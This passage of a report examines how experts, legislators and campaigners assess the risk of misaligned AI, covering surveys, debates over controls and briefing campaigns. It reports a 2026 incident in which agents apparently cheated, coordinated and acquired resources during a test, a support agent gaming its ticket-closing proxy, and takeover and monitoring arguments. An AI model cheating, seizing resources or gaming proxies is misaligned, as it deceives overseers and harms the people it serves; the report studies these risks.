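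Respondents also rated their agreement with nine statements about AI. Field found that people who agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn a badly behaved AI off. Field calls this view "AI as controllable tool". The opposing view, "AI as uncontrollable agent", combines the beliefs that self-preservation drives will emerge and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

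These are clusters of statements, so they do not establish that experts fall into two camps. The same pattern would appear if experts' levels of concern were spread evenly from low to high. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought such risks were overstated, at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

People who knew the safety concepts were more worried. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Among those who knew instrumental convergence, 29% expected future AIs to be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the rest. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Field concludes that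 some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

### Why the correlation does not settle it

Learning about instrumental convergence could make people worry, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about AI safety, and some of them work on it. Someone who came across the idea once, found it unconvincing and never returned to it would probably tick "know a little", so the survey would count an informed rejection as a lack of familiarity.

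The safety researchers in the sample make this problem worse. Every average Field gives for them is a multiple of one-seventh, so there were probably only seven. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated at 1.57, while everyone else averaged about 3.3. If they also rated their familiarity with instrumental convergence a little over two points higher than the others rated theirs, these seven could produce most of the correlation, even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else.

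As an experiment within the survey, Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts and repeated the nine statements afterwards. Three of the texts were an excerpt in which Stuart Russell summarises the alignment problem, a warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a dramatic account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but no text had a clear effect.

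Field suggests that the experts' worldviews resisted change. It is just as likely that the experiment was too small to detect a change. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of half a point on the five-point scale. Nobody checked whether the readers understood what they had read, either.

Some of the written comments were clearly informed. One respondent complained that the reading extrapolated from a graph and ignored the possibility of a plateau, a point on which people who study AI trends disagree. Another said the real danger was slow damage to society, such as rising inequality, rather than rogue AI. Field selected these comments, so they can't show how common such reasons are.

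### Critics who know the concepts

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most detailed case of this kind in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They clearly understand the idea. They define misalignment as a system working as designed or commanded when the design or command does not match what people intended, because objectives are hard to specify completely. They discuss the boat that circled for points and accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely.

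Some doubters disagree with the step in the argument where a capable system gains power. They say a company will not put a system in charge of anything important until it has done well at less important work. In their example, a robot is sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it, so it would never gain control of the world's steel supply.

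A system might behave well during tests and badly once it had power. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as an engineering problem, since developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception. They would also rely on protections outside the model, such as limiting a system's access to what its task requires, monitoring it, and using circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a set limit. If the support desk could close only ten tickets an hour without human approval, its wrong goal would do much less damage.

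Narayanan and Kapoor offer self-driving cars as evidence that careless companies lose out in the market. Waymo had a strong safety record and became the leader, while Cruise lost its licence after worse results and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But they also say that social media companies neglected safety without suffering in the same way, because harms were hard to trace to a product. The ticket system is more like social media than like a car, because its customers give up slowly while its reports look excellent. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, although rivalry could lead armed forces to trust a system too early.

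"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning one that may turn out to be zero once we know more. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was either on course or it wasn't, and better measurements could settle which. A speculative risk isn't necessarily small, and someone could accept the label and still want to pay for research to settle the question.

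Members of the AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They dispute the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that outside controls can make it safe without alignment. These disagreements concern forecasts and engineering, so a better explanation of proxy objectives would not resolve them.

Other critics accept that AI is risky but think the classic argument is outdated. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* finds significant weaknesses in the ideas behind the paperclip story, partly because the most advanced systems now seem much more human. This criticism is related to the objection that a capable model will know what people meant.

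### Two statements to the Senate

On 6 December 2023 the US Senate held a closed forum on AI risk and "doomsday scenarios". Two of the written statements show that people who know about alignment can still disagree about what to do.

Bourgon (2023), the chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told senators that developers would probably soon build systems better than people at most mental work. He expected the systems to keep improving after that, because when people have automated tasks such as chess, machines have soon surpassed them. Developers "grow" these systems by training and do not understand how they work, so they cannot make sure that the systems' goals match people's. He concluded that without strict global checks, people would lose control and the most likely outcome was human extinction. He noted that humans have wiped out many species without hating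 them, because our goals conflicted with their interests.

Omaar (2023), an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, listed misaligned systems among possible dangers, such as an AI that launches weapons, or refuses to, against human wishes. But she objected to calling such systems "God-like AI", a phrase from a widely read newspaper article, because she thought it was meant to polarise people. She compared the alarm to earlier fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth.

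The comparison is a version of the debunking argument, and it shows the argument's limits. Physicists dismissed the fear of a black hole because cosmic rays have caused more energetic collisions in the atmosphere for billions of years without destroying the Earth, not because the fear was dramatic. No similar natural experiment exists for advanced AI. Omaar also said that policymakers could not tell which experts were right and had to contend with the risk. She proposed an institute to define human-level AI, look for signs of it and prepare a response, much as astronomers search for signals from other civilisations.

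| Step in the argument | Bourgon | Omaar | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers build very capable systems | Likely, and soon | Unknown, so watch for signs | Capabilities will grow, but use will spread slowly |
| 2. Some have wrong goals and look good enough to deploy | Yes, since nobody understands them | Possible | Possible, but earlier failures should block important uses |
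| 3. Some seek power over people | Their goals will conflict with ours | Not discussed | Depends on unproven assumptions |
| 4. People fail to stop them | Yes, without global checks | Undecided, so prepare a response | Unlikely with good controls |

Bourgon and Omaar differ most on steps 1 and 4. Omaar's institute would be useful only if people had time to respond after detecting human-level AI, whereas Bourgon thought people would probably lose control soon after it became possible to build something smarter. Narayanan and Kapoor reject Bourgon's chess example. They say games mislead us because slow calculation doesn't hold people back in most real work, and because people can use AI themselves. Bourgon's statement also has a gap, since beating people at chess is weak evidence of being able to outmanoeuvre a government.

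### What the incidents of 2026 changed

The attack on Hugging Face gave both sides a real case to argue about. According to The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control*, such incidents revived an old disagreement over whether to make AI systems' goals reliable or to control the systems from outside.

In May, Narayanan and Kapoor mostly discussed misuse in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They wanted governments to protect hospitals, power grids and other weak targets instead of restricting what AI companies may release. In September, they admitted in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are still developing and testing a system. They also admitted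 that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions and had underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking.

The first two admissions weaken the story of the paperclip robot. OpenAI's agents did harm during a test, before anyone had decided whether to trust them with important work. But Kapoor and Narayanan have not adopted Bourgon's conclusion. They argue that known control methods would have prevented the attack, and that extra spending would achieve more on control than on alignment. They also note that the agents' behaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's expectation that dangerous abilities will arrive gradually enough for people to react. They now want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

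Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* draws the opposite conclusion from the attack. Critics had said that language models made the paperclip story obsolete because these models imitate people and have no goals. The blog replies that companies now also train models to complete long tasks, which teaches them to pursue success. It accepts that the agents were in a sense only doing what OpenAI told them, but says misalignment was always expected to look like that. Its author, Scott Alexander, also worked on *AI 2027*, so he had made this argument before the attack. That counts somewhat in the argument's favour, but it also gave him a stake in being proved right.

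In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) says that the attack followed almost the same course as an AI takeover attempt would. He co-invented a standard method of training models on human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He would put the chance of a takeover at about 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. But he also says that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Step 3 is about whether more capable agents would differ in these respects, so someone who doubted that step before July can reasonably still doubt it.

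Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), who work at Bourgon's institute, stress in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that groups of agents coordinated to cheat and to acquire resources. Instrumental convergence predicts that agents will acquire resources, but a hacking test encourages them to do so. Seeing agents do the same while answering support tickets would be better evidence.

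In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to calling the agents rogue. They think the word draws investigators' attention away from the choices OpenAI's managers made, and could help the company defend itself. That is a fair warning about blame, but bad management and a wrong goal can both be causes. A company that is responsible for what its agents do still needs to know why they do it.

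### When knowledge changes minds

The deficit model of science communication assumes that people disagree with experts because they lack knowledge, and will change their minds once they have it. The sociologist Brian Wynne found a well-known counterexample among sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. After the Chernobyl accident, officials expected radioactive caesium to clear from the hills within weeks. They had relied on studies of clay soils, but caesium stays available to plants much longer in the peaty soil of the hills. Some farms remained under restrictions until 2012. The farmers doubted the experts partly because they knew the land better.

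More knowledge can also leave people further apart. Dan Kahan and colleagues reported in 2012 that, among about 1,500 Americans, those who knew more science and were better with numbers were more divided along cultural lines over climate change, though no more worried about it on average. One explanation is that skilled reasoners are better at defending what their group believes, but a survey cannot prove this.

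Teaching people a mechanism they don't know has worked better. Michael Ranney and Dav Clark found in 2016 that very few Americans could explain how greenhouse gases warm the planet. After reading a 400-word explanation, people, including conservatives, understood the mechanism better and were more inclined to accept that global warming is happening. Knowledge can also reduce fear. When Jonathon McPhetres and colleagues taught students the science of genetic modification over five weeks, the students came to see modified food as less risky.

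Like the lesson on greenhouse gases, a short lesson on proxy objectives explains a mechanism that few people could describe. But scientists broadly agree on what follows from the greenhouse effect, while experts disagree about what follows from a misspecified goal. A lesson could therefore persuade people that proxies fail but not that this will end in catastrophe. It could even leave people calmer if they had imagined a machine that hates people. At the Harvard event, the only two self-described experts who changed their estimates lowered them.

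### Separating the explanations

Researchers could use the proposed experiment on hospital waiting times to learn why people doubt the argument. They would run it only on doubters and ask them, before and after the lesson on proxy objectives, how probable each step of the argument is. The lesson should not mention catastrophe, or the experiment would test persuasion as well as understanding.

Suppose 30% of the untaught group and 70% of the taught group pass the prediction test, and the taught group's average estimate of the probability of catastrophe is two percentage points higher. The lesson then helped an extra 40% of the taught group understand the idea. If it affected estimates only through understanding, it raised those people's estimates by an average of about $2/0.4 = 5$ percentage points. If doubters started at 5% and committed believers are at 50%, missing the idea would explain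 about a ninth of the 45-point gap.

Such a study would have to be large. If people's estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points, reliably detecting a two-point difference takes about 2,500 people in each group, more than a hundred times as many as read each of Field's texts. Researchers would need fewer people if they also used each person's first estimate.

The argument aimed at believers also needs a test. Researchers could teach a randomly chosen half of a group of believers how monitoring, limited access and staged deployment work, and again check that they had understood. If their estimates of the risk then fell sharply, part of their belief would have come from not knowing about these safeguards.

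## How policymakers take in evidence about unfamiliar risks

Even if experts and voters change their minds about AI, the law changes only when legislators and officials act. They deal with dozens of subjects at once, usually through summaries written by others, and they have to answer for their decisions. Researchers have tested how well policymakers handle probabilities and respond to new evidence, but the tests involved coins, school programmes, tax letters and bridges, so applying the results to AI takes some guesswork.

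### Coin tosses in Parliament

In late 2011, interviewers asked 97 British members of Parliament (MPs) how likely a coin is to land heads twice in a row. Masters reports in *Behind the numbers* that 40% correctly answered 25%. When the Royal Statistical Society commissioned a similar survey of 101 MPs ten years later, 52% were right. MPs had probably improved, but the samples were small, and the change could plausibly be anything from a fall of 1 percentage point to a rise of 24.

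The public did worse than MPs on the coin question. In the Royal Statistical Society's *Heads or tails?*, only a quarter of 2,001 British adults answered correctly, and two in five chose 50%. But MPs may overrate their own ability with numbers. According to Practical Ethics' *What is the chance of an MP being wrong?*, about 75% of MPs in the earlier survey felt confident with numbers. Since 60% got the coin question wrong, at least a third must have been both confident and wrong.

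The same multiplication applies to any argument with several steps. If each of the five steps from a wrong goal to a catastrophe had an 80% chance of being true, given the steps before it, the chance that all five were true would be 33%. A legislator who finds every step likely and doesn't multiply may conclude that catastrophe is likely too. Poor numeracy could therefore lead people to overestimate the risk from AI as well as to overlook it.

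The later survey also asked MPs about a virus test that wrongly gives a positive result to one uninfected person in 1,000. Asked how likely it is that someone who tests positive has the virus, only 16% correctly answered that they had not been told enough to know. The chance depends on how common the virus is. If the test never misses an infection, a positive result means a 91% chance of infection when one person in 100 has the virus, but a 9% chance when one person in 10,000 has it.

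A worrying result in a safety test of an AI system poses the same problem, because its meaning depends partly on how common dangerous systems are. A health agency can measure how common a virus is, but nobody has a comparable figure for AI. A legislator who is good at statistics would notice that the figure is missing but couldn't supply it. The quiz also tested MPs alone, whereas at work they can ask staff to check the reasoning.

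### What "a serious possibility" means

In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped produce the report, later told a State Department official that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant by it, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

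Ten years later, the American military chiefs told President Kennedy that a planned invasion of Cuba had a "fair chance" of success. The officer who drafted the phrase said afterwards he had meant odds of three to one against. Kennedy approved a version of the plan, and the invasion failed.

The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested how people interpret the probability phrases used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments. When the panel calls something "very unlikely", it means a probability of 10% or less. In an experiment published in 2009, 223 volunteers read sentences from the panel's reports and estimated the probabilities the phrases stood for. Their answers varied widely and were generally much closer to 50% than the panel intended. Giving readers a table of the official meanings helped little, but printing the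 numbers next to the phrase in each sentence brought their answers closer to those meanings. A later study in 24 countries found the same pattern.

Budescu's participants were members of the public. Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser tested national security professionals and reported in 2017 that those given probabilities as numbers rather than words were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to wait for further information. But when the professionals estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially if they were poor at estimating.

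For a possible catastrophe, even the climate panel's definition is too coarse. A risk of 10% and a risk of 0.01% both count as "very unlikely", although one is a thousand times the other. Printing a number next to the phrase would fix this only if experts agreed on the number, and for AI they do not. The Center for AI Safety's statement about extinction gives no probability, so someone who put the risk at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both sign it. A briefing that gave both figures would be more informative than one that called the risk "serious", but it might also mislead. The climate panel's ranges draw on measurements and tested models, whereas a figure for AI catastrophe is mostly one person's judgement, and readers cannot see that difference from the numbers alone.

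### How much a new study moves an official

Budescu's work is about whether readers receive the message that experts intended. Even if they do, they may not believe it.

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, studied belief and action in two experiments with Brazilian local governments. The first involved 764 officials, almost half of them mayors. They estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality, and most then saw the result of a real trial from Jamaica, Colombia or the United States and estimated again. On average, their new belief was close to

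$$b_1 = \tfrac{2}{3}\,b_0 + \tfrac{1}{3}\,s$$

where $b_0$ is the old belief and $s$ is the trial's result. An official who expected a gain of 0.4 standard deviations and read about a trial that found 0.1 would move to 0.3.

Officials varied widely around this average. About 28% did not change their estimate, and 15% moved it away from the trial's result. Some of this may come from rounding, since they could only answer in steps of 0.1. They gave larger trials more weight, but the increase was much smaller than statistical theory suggests. The American trial, for instance, had 38 times as many participants as one in Michigan. In a simple model, the weight on the trial relative to the old belief should also have been 38 times as high, but it was only about 5 times as high.

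In the second experiment, Hjort and colleagues randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors at a conference and invited them to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. About 38% of those invited came. When interviewers telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, 32% of the comparison group were using such reminders. Attending the session raised the likelihood of using them by an estimated 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect could be anything from almost nothing to about 21 points.

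This is the most encouraging result for anyone who hopes to influence policy with evidence, because it measured what governments did, not just what officials said. But the letters were cheap, easy to send and politically harmless, and several randomised trials had shown that they work. A law on advanced AI has none of these advantages. The mayors may also have acted because they heard of the idea, regardless of the evidence.

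The formula for beliefs is also hard to apply to AI, because no trial can measure the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose an official who thinks the risk is 5% treats an expert's opinion the way the Brazilian officials treated a trial. An expert who says 50% would raise the official's estimate to 20%, while one who says 1% would lower it to just under 4%. The official's view would depend heavily on which expert they heard from. But nobody has shown that officials treat opinions and trials alike, and they may well discount an expert who has no data.

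### Good news and wide margins

*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) surveyed 400 people connected with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, mostly programme officers and mid-level staff from government ministries, and the rest were researchers and development agency staff. The policymakers knew less about development programmes than the researchers did, but expected them to work better and were more confident in that expectation.

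Everyone then saw invented results that were better or worse than they had expected. In the main analysis, people gave good news about 0.17 more weight than bad news, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the new result and 1 means adopting it completely. The difference was smaller and statistically unclear when Vivalt and Coville left out people whose answers fell outside that scale. There was also weaker evidence that people paid too little attention to how precise a result was.

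To show how much these two biases could matter, Vivalt and Coville simulated someone learning about six studies of a programme that gives families cash. An unbiased person would then expect the programme to raise school enrolment by 4.1 percentage points, with a 95% range 3.2 points wide. A typical participant would be slightly too optimistic, expecting 4.5 points, and much too confident, with a range only 2.2 points wide.

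Hjort and colleagues found no preference for good news among the Brazilian officials. The two results may not conflict, since both are imprecise and the samples were very different. It is also unclear whether such a preference would extend to AI risk, because the participants were judging programmes that governments might run, and people may react differently to news about threats. If it did, officials would give too much weight to studies suggesting that the danger is smaller than they feared.

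The finding about precision is more worrying for a risk with disputed probabilities, because the range then matters more than any single estimate. But officials don't ignore uncertainty completely. In another part of the survey, 308 people decided how to divide real money between cash payments, school meals and further research. Those who saw wider margins of error gave 8.4 percentage points less to cash payments and 5.7 points more to research. Friedman's national security professionals also wanted more information when they saw numbers. Officials who hear that experts disagree about AI may therefore pay for studies before they support restrictions, which is sensible if the results arrive in time.

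### Politicians' biases and the next election

*Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) compared serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel with ordinary citizens on the same decision tasks. The politicians were at least as prone to several common biases as the citizens.

In one task, 382 politicians voted on whether to extend a small loan programme, and sunk costs (money already spent that cannot be recovered) influenced them more than they influenced citizens. In another, 377 politicians favoured a policy more when it was presented as the existing one. A third task, with 155 politicians, tested framing by describing the same outcomes as either gains or losses. The University of Toronto's *This fallacy may explain why U.S. Republicans have made some unpopular decisions* reports that framing affected politicians about as much as citizens.

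All three biases could influence decisions about AI. Where there are few rules, a preference for the existing policy favours keeping it that way. A government that has spent heavily on data centres may be reluctant to restrict what runs in them. "A 95% chance that nothing terrible happens" sounds better than "a 5% chance of catastrophe". These are only predictions, because the tasks offered a few clearly described options, whereas politicians dealing with AI also have to work out what the options are.

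People often suppose that politicians neglect distant dangers because they think only of the next election. Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023) tested this in *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters* by asking more than 1,500 local politicians in Canada to imagine a major bridge in bad repair. They could patch it within months, which would keep it open for ten years, or spend five years building a new one that would last at least sixty.

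How soon politicians faced re-election made no detectable difference to their choice, but those who thought voters focus on the long term (35%) were more willing to build the new bridge than those who thought voters focus on the short term (about 48%). Politicians were less willing to build it in later years of the survey, when the question described the traffic jams more vividly. This fits the idea that immediate disruption deters them, though the comparison was between different years, not randomly assigned groups.

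If the same holds for AI, a campaigner might achieve more by showing legislators that voters care about the future than by explaining proxy objectives again. But the study probably shows how politicians behave in an easier case, because everyone agrees that a collapsing bridge is a problem and that a new one solves it. People don't agree on whether misaligned AI is a problem or on what would solve it.

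### When politicians are ready to act

In 2017, Paul Cairney, who studies public policy, and the psychologist Richard Kwiatkowski turned findings like these into advice for researchers. They recommend summarising evidence to suit how a policymaker already thinks about the subject, since nobody has time to read everything. They also advise researchers to look for the right moment and build trust with the people involved, because policy seldom develops in orderly stages. The advice draws on psychology and studies of government, but they did not test it as a whole.

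The first recommendation has a drawback when the risk is misspecified goals. A minister who thinks of AI in terms of hostile states will understand a warning about stolen models much faster than one about flawed objectives, and may then support measures that deal only with theft.

Their point about timing draws heavily on the work of the political scientist John Kingdon, who conducted 247 interviews with people in and around the American federal government in the late 1970s, mostly about health and transport. He wanted to know why some ideas suddenly receive attention after years of neglect. In his account, this happens only when people see a condition as a problem and, at the same time, a workable proposal is available and the political situation is favourable, for instance because a new government has taken office. Kingdon called such a moment a policy window and observed that it usually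 closes quickly.

The search for dangerous asteroids is a good example. Astronomers working with NASA proposed a telescope survey in 1992, when few politicians were interested. In July 1994, fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and left dark marks as large as the Earth. That same week, a committee of the House of Representatives asked NASA for a plan to find the large asteroids and comets that might threaten us. By 1998, NASA had set a goal of finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide within ten years.

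No one alive had seen such an object hit the Earth, so politicians can act on a danger outside their experience. But scientists could estimate the frequency of impacts from craters, they agreed on what to do first, and no industry stood to lose from a telescope survey. An AI incident may convince politicians that there is a problem before experts agree on a remedy. Kingdon's account suggests that politicians would then either do nothing or adopt a proposal already available, perhaps one written for a different problem.

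The theory explains past events better than it predicts future ones. Once a law has passed, researchers can easily find a problem, a proposal and a political opportunity that came together beforehand. They less often study cases where all three were present and no law passed. The theory would be a stronger guide to AI policy if someone used it to predict which bills would pass.

### Managing risks without picturing them

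Policymakers already deal with many dangers that few of them could explain. One is financial contagion, in which one bank's failure spreads to others because they had lent it money, or because they own similar assets and all have to sell as prices fall. In 2010 the United States Congress set up a council of regulators to watch for such dangers and required the central bank to run regular stress tests, which check whether each large bank would still have enough capital after a hypothetical severe recession. A legislator can act on the results without being able to trace how a loss would spread through the system.

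European food law also separates risk assessors, who study how dangerous something is, from risk managers, who decide what to do about it (Maxim, Mazzocchi and colleagues, 2021, *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*). Technical standards serve much the same purpose in other industries. Standards for car electronics and aircraft software, for example, set out how thoroughly engineers must check a system, given the harm it could do (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*). Ministers don't need an intuitive sense of software failure to require manufacturers to follow these standards.

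This counts against the claim that governments cannot manage AI risk until politicians grasp it intuitively. However, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council after the 2008 financial crisis, and the European Union founded its food safety agency in 2002 after the mad cow disease scandal. Both bodies could learn from what had gone wrong. An institution for preventing loss of control over AI would have to start with much less experience.

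A standard is also a proxy objective, so companies can meet it while defeating its purpose, as the support system did when it closed tickets. Before 2008, international rules let banks hold little capital against securities with top credit ratings, which gave banks a reason to produce and buy highly rated securities that were riskier than their ratings implied. Someone has to understand the danger well enough to notice when companies do this.

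Barrett and colleagues note that the most advanced AI systems have no equivalent of the car and aircraft standards, so developers must decide for themselves how much checking is enough. They can justify that decision with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use. Barrett and colleagues examined a small part of a safety case, about misuse for hacking. That part had seven components. If the components are independent and all must hold, 95% confidence in the conclusion requires about 99.3% confidence in each. With seventy such components, the same confidence in each would give only 61% confidence in the conclusion. Several separate arguments for the same claim might give more confidence, but Barrett and colleagues expect very high confidence to be hard to reach, particularly where it depends on judgements about the future.

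One suggestion is to show executives the level of confidence in pictures instead of text, because those who decide whether to release a system may have little technical training. Legislators could leave the details to specialists, as they do when regulating banks and food. They would first have to vote to create and fund a body that employs those specialists, and decide how much risk it should accept.

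## What briefings and incidents did to lawmakers' views of AI risk

Legislators will create such a body only if enough of them think the danger warrants one. Campaigners began trying to convince them one at a time in late 2024, and events in the summer and autumn of 2026 helped. The evidence about what changed legislators' minds is observational, since nobody randomly assigned them to briefings. Many of the figures also come from campaigners, who want stricter laws and have reason to report success.

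### Seventy briefings in Britain

ControlAI is a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes the briefings that García Martínez, one of its policy advisers, gave to British parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, usually with a colleague. Just over a third of the parliamentarians were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

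She found that 80 to 85% of the lawmakers she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, which mostly meant that they occasionally used ChatGPT for simple tasks such as help with a speech. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom deal mainly with constituents' problems, so offices rarely have anyone with time to study AI. One in three of the lawmakers later supported ControlAI's campaign publicly, although people had told her at the start that none would back such a strongly worded statement. She gives this figure more weight than lawmakers' friendly comments, because parliamentarians are polite and rarely tell visitors that a meeting was a waste of time.

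García Martínez advises against opening with the claim that AI could cause extinction. The listener will ask how, and a campaigner alone has too little standing to answer convincingly. She opens instead with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and its signatories, explaining who the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are and pointing out the heads of the big AI companies on the list. Some parliamentarians are visibly surprised. She then asks what could be worrying these people, which leads into how developers make AI systems.

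That part of the briefing depends on inferential distance, the number of steps between an idea and what the listener already accepts. García Martínez quotes Yudkowsky's warning that people who explain something badly often go back one step when they need to go back two or more. For example, listeners who don't know how training works won't follow a speaker who starts by saying that AI systems can scheme. She also leaves out most technical detail, because parliamentarians who support a campaign must be able to explain why in their own words.

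One of the lines she recommends is "AI is grown, not built". Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but an AI system gets its abilities from training, and inspecting the result tells its developers little about how it works. The slogan helps explain why a company might not know what goal its system has learned. It doesn't explain why the goal would be wrong, since farmers can grow the crop they want without understanding its biochemistry. To see why, the listener needs to know that training keeps whatever scores well. "Grown" could also make the system sound alive.

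Her account illustrates two familiar difficulties. A staff member told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!", and she says such views are fairly common. They lead people to judge future systems by the dullest uses of present ones. Others assumed that a system must be conscious or evil to scheme, meaning to secretly pursue a goal its developers did not intend. She replies that the system need only conclude correctly that the strategy its developers intended is not the best one for its own goals. These are anecdotes, and she gives no count of the people who held either belief.

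Campaigners may mistake some disagreements for misconceptions. One parliamentarian said that if a company's AI posed unacceptable risks, the board would stop it. García Martínez treats this as an unexamined assumption and suggests asking whether boards always prevent harm. But how well companies restrain themselves is part of the dispute over step 4 of the argument. Kapoor and Narayanan, who know that argument well, also trusted companies' precautions more before the attack on Hugging Face than after it.

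### What a signature shows

Andrea (2026), of ControlAI, reports that more than 110 British lawmakers had supported the campaign by January 2026, and that about half of those briefed went on to support it. By March, ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries and more than 90 congressional offices in the United States.

lgonza and a co-author, from outside ControlAI, reached a similar estimate. They put the conversion rate at 48.5% and counted 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, after at least 160 meetings. They acknowledge that they are not independent of ControlAI. They belong to a community that some of its staff founded, used its data, and received its comments on their draft.

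The 48.5% rate leaves out politicians who signed without a meeting or before their meeting started. If all 160 meetings were with people who had not yet signed, briefings produced about 78 of the 125 signatures, and the other 47 came some other way. The rise from one in three to nearly one in two is also hard to interpret. If the first 70 briefings won over 23 people, the next 90 must have won over about 55, or 61%. The pitch may have improved, but some early listeners may also have signed months later, and signing is less risky when more colleagues have already signed.

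The statement has three parts. The first reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. The second says that specialised AI is useful but that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". The third is a request for the British government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems. A parliamentarian who doubted that AI could cause extinction could honestly sign the first part, because it only reports what other people have said.

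A signature is therefore a public action and some evidence that the lawmaker believes superintelligence would be dangerous, but very weak evidence that they understand why. The statement does not mention goals, and someone might sign it out of distrust of technology companies, fear of hostile states or respect for Hinton. We also don't know how many would have signed after only reading the statement, since lawmakers who accept a meeting are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the invitation.

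This matters for ControlAI's strategy because Andrea argues that countries will not make the sacrifices needed to prevent superintelligence without "genuine understanding and conviction". ControlAI could check whether parliamentarians understand the risk by phoning them a month after their briefing and asking how they would explain to a constituent why an AI system might do something its developers never wanted.

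In March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs, including some signatories, proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI helped draft it, and the Commons had not considered it by early May. Ministers, who control most legislation, met far more often with the AI industry than with ControlAI. lgonza counts at least 530 recorded meetings on AI between ministers and the industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. But ControlAI was aiming at ordinary members of Parliament, so these counts show who had access to ministers, not how well each side argued.

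### Why famous names might work on politicians

ControlAI relies heavily on expert authority, but the argument from expert opinion ranked last among the ten arguments AI Impacts tested on the American public. Engagious also found that warnings from company executives did not convince conservatives.

The names of famous signatories may have influenced people in Parliament less than García Martínez believes. She did not compare briefings with and without the names, and most of each 45-minute or so briefing must have been spent on other things. The names might only persuade a busy person to keep listening. AI Impacts' readers, by contrast, saw only a short argument, with nobody there to explain further.

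The requests also differed, since AI Impacts asked survey participants for a probability and ControlAI asked politicians to take a public position. Politicians have to defend that position to colleagues and voters, and they can point to the Nobel laureates on ControlAI's list even if the list didn't change their own estimate of the risk. Survey participants don't have to defend their answers. The low figure in AI Impacts' text may also have made the text less persuasive, whereas ControlAI's list contains only names.

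Researchers could separate these explanations by randomising how briefings open. Half of the parliamentarians would see the signatories first and half would hear the ticket story first. All would privately estimate the risk before and after. If the names led more parliamentarians to sign but did not change their estimates, the names would be serving as political cover. Researchers could also show members of the public the same list, with and without a percentage. With 80 briefings in each half, roughly what ControlAI managed in sixteen months, the test would reliably detect a difference of about 22 percentage points in the signing rate but would often miss a smaller one.

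### A briefing book for people who disagree

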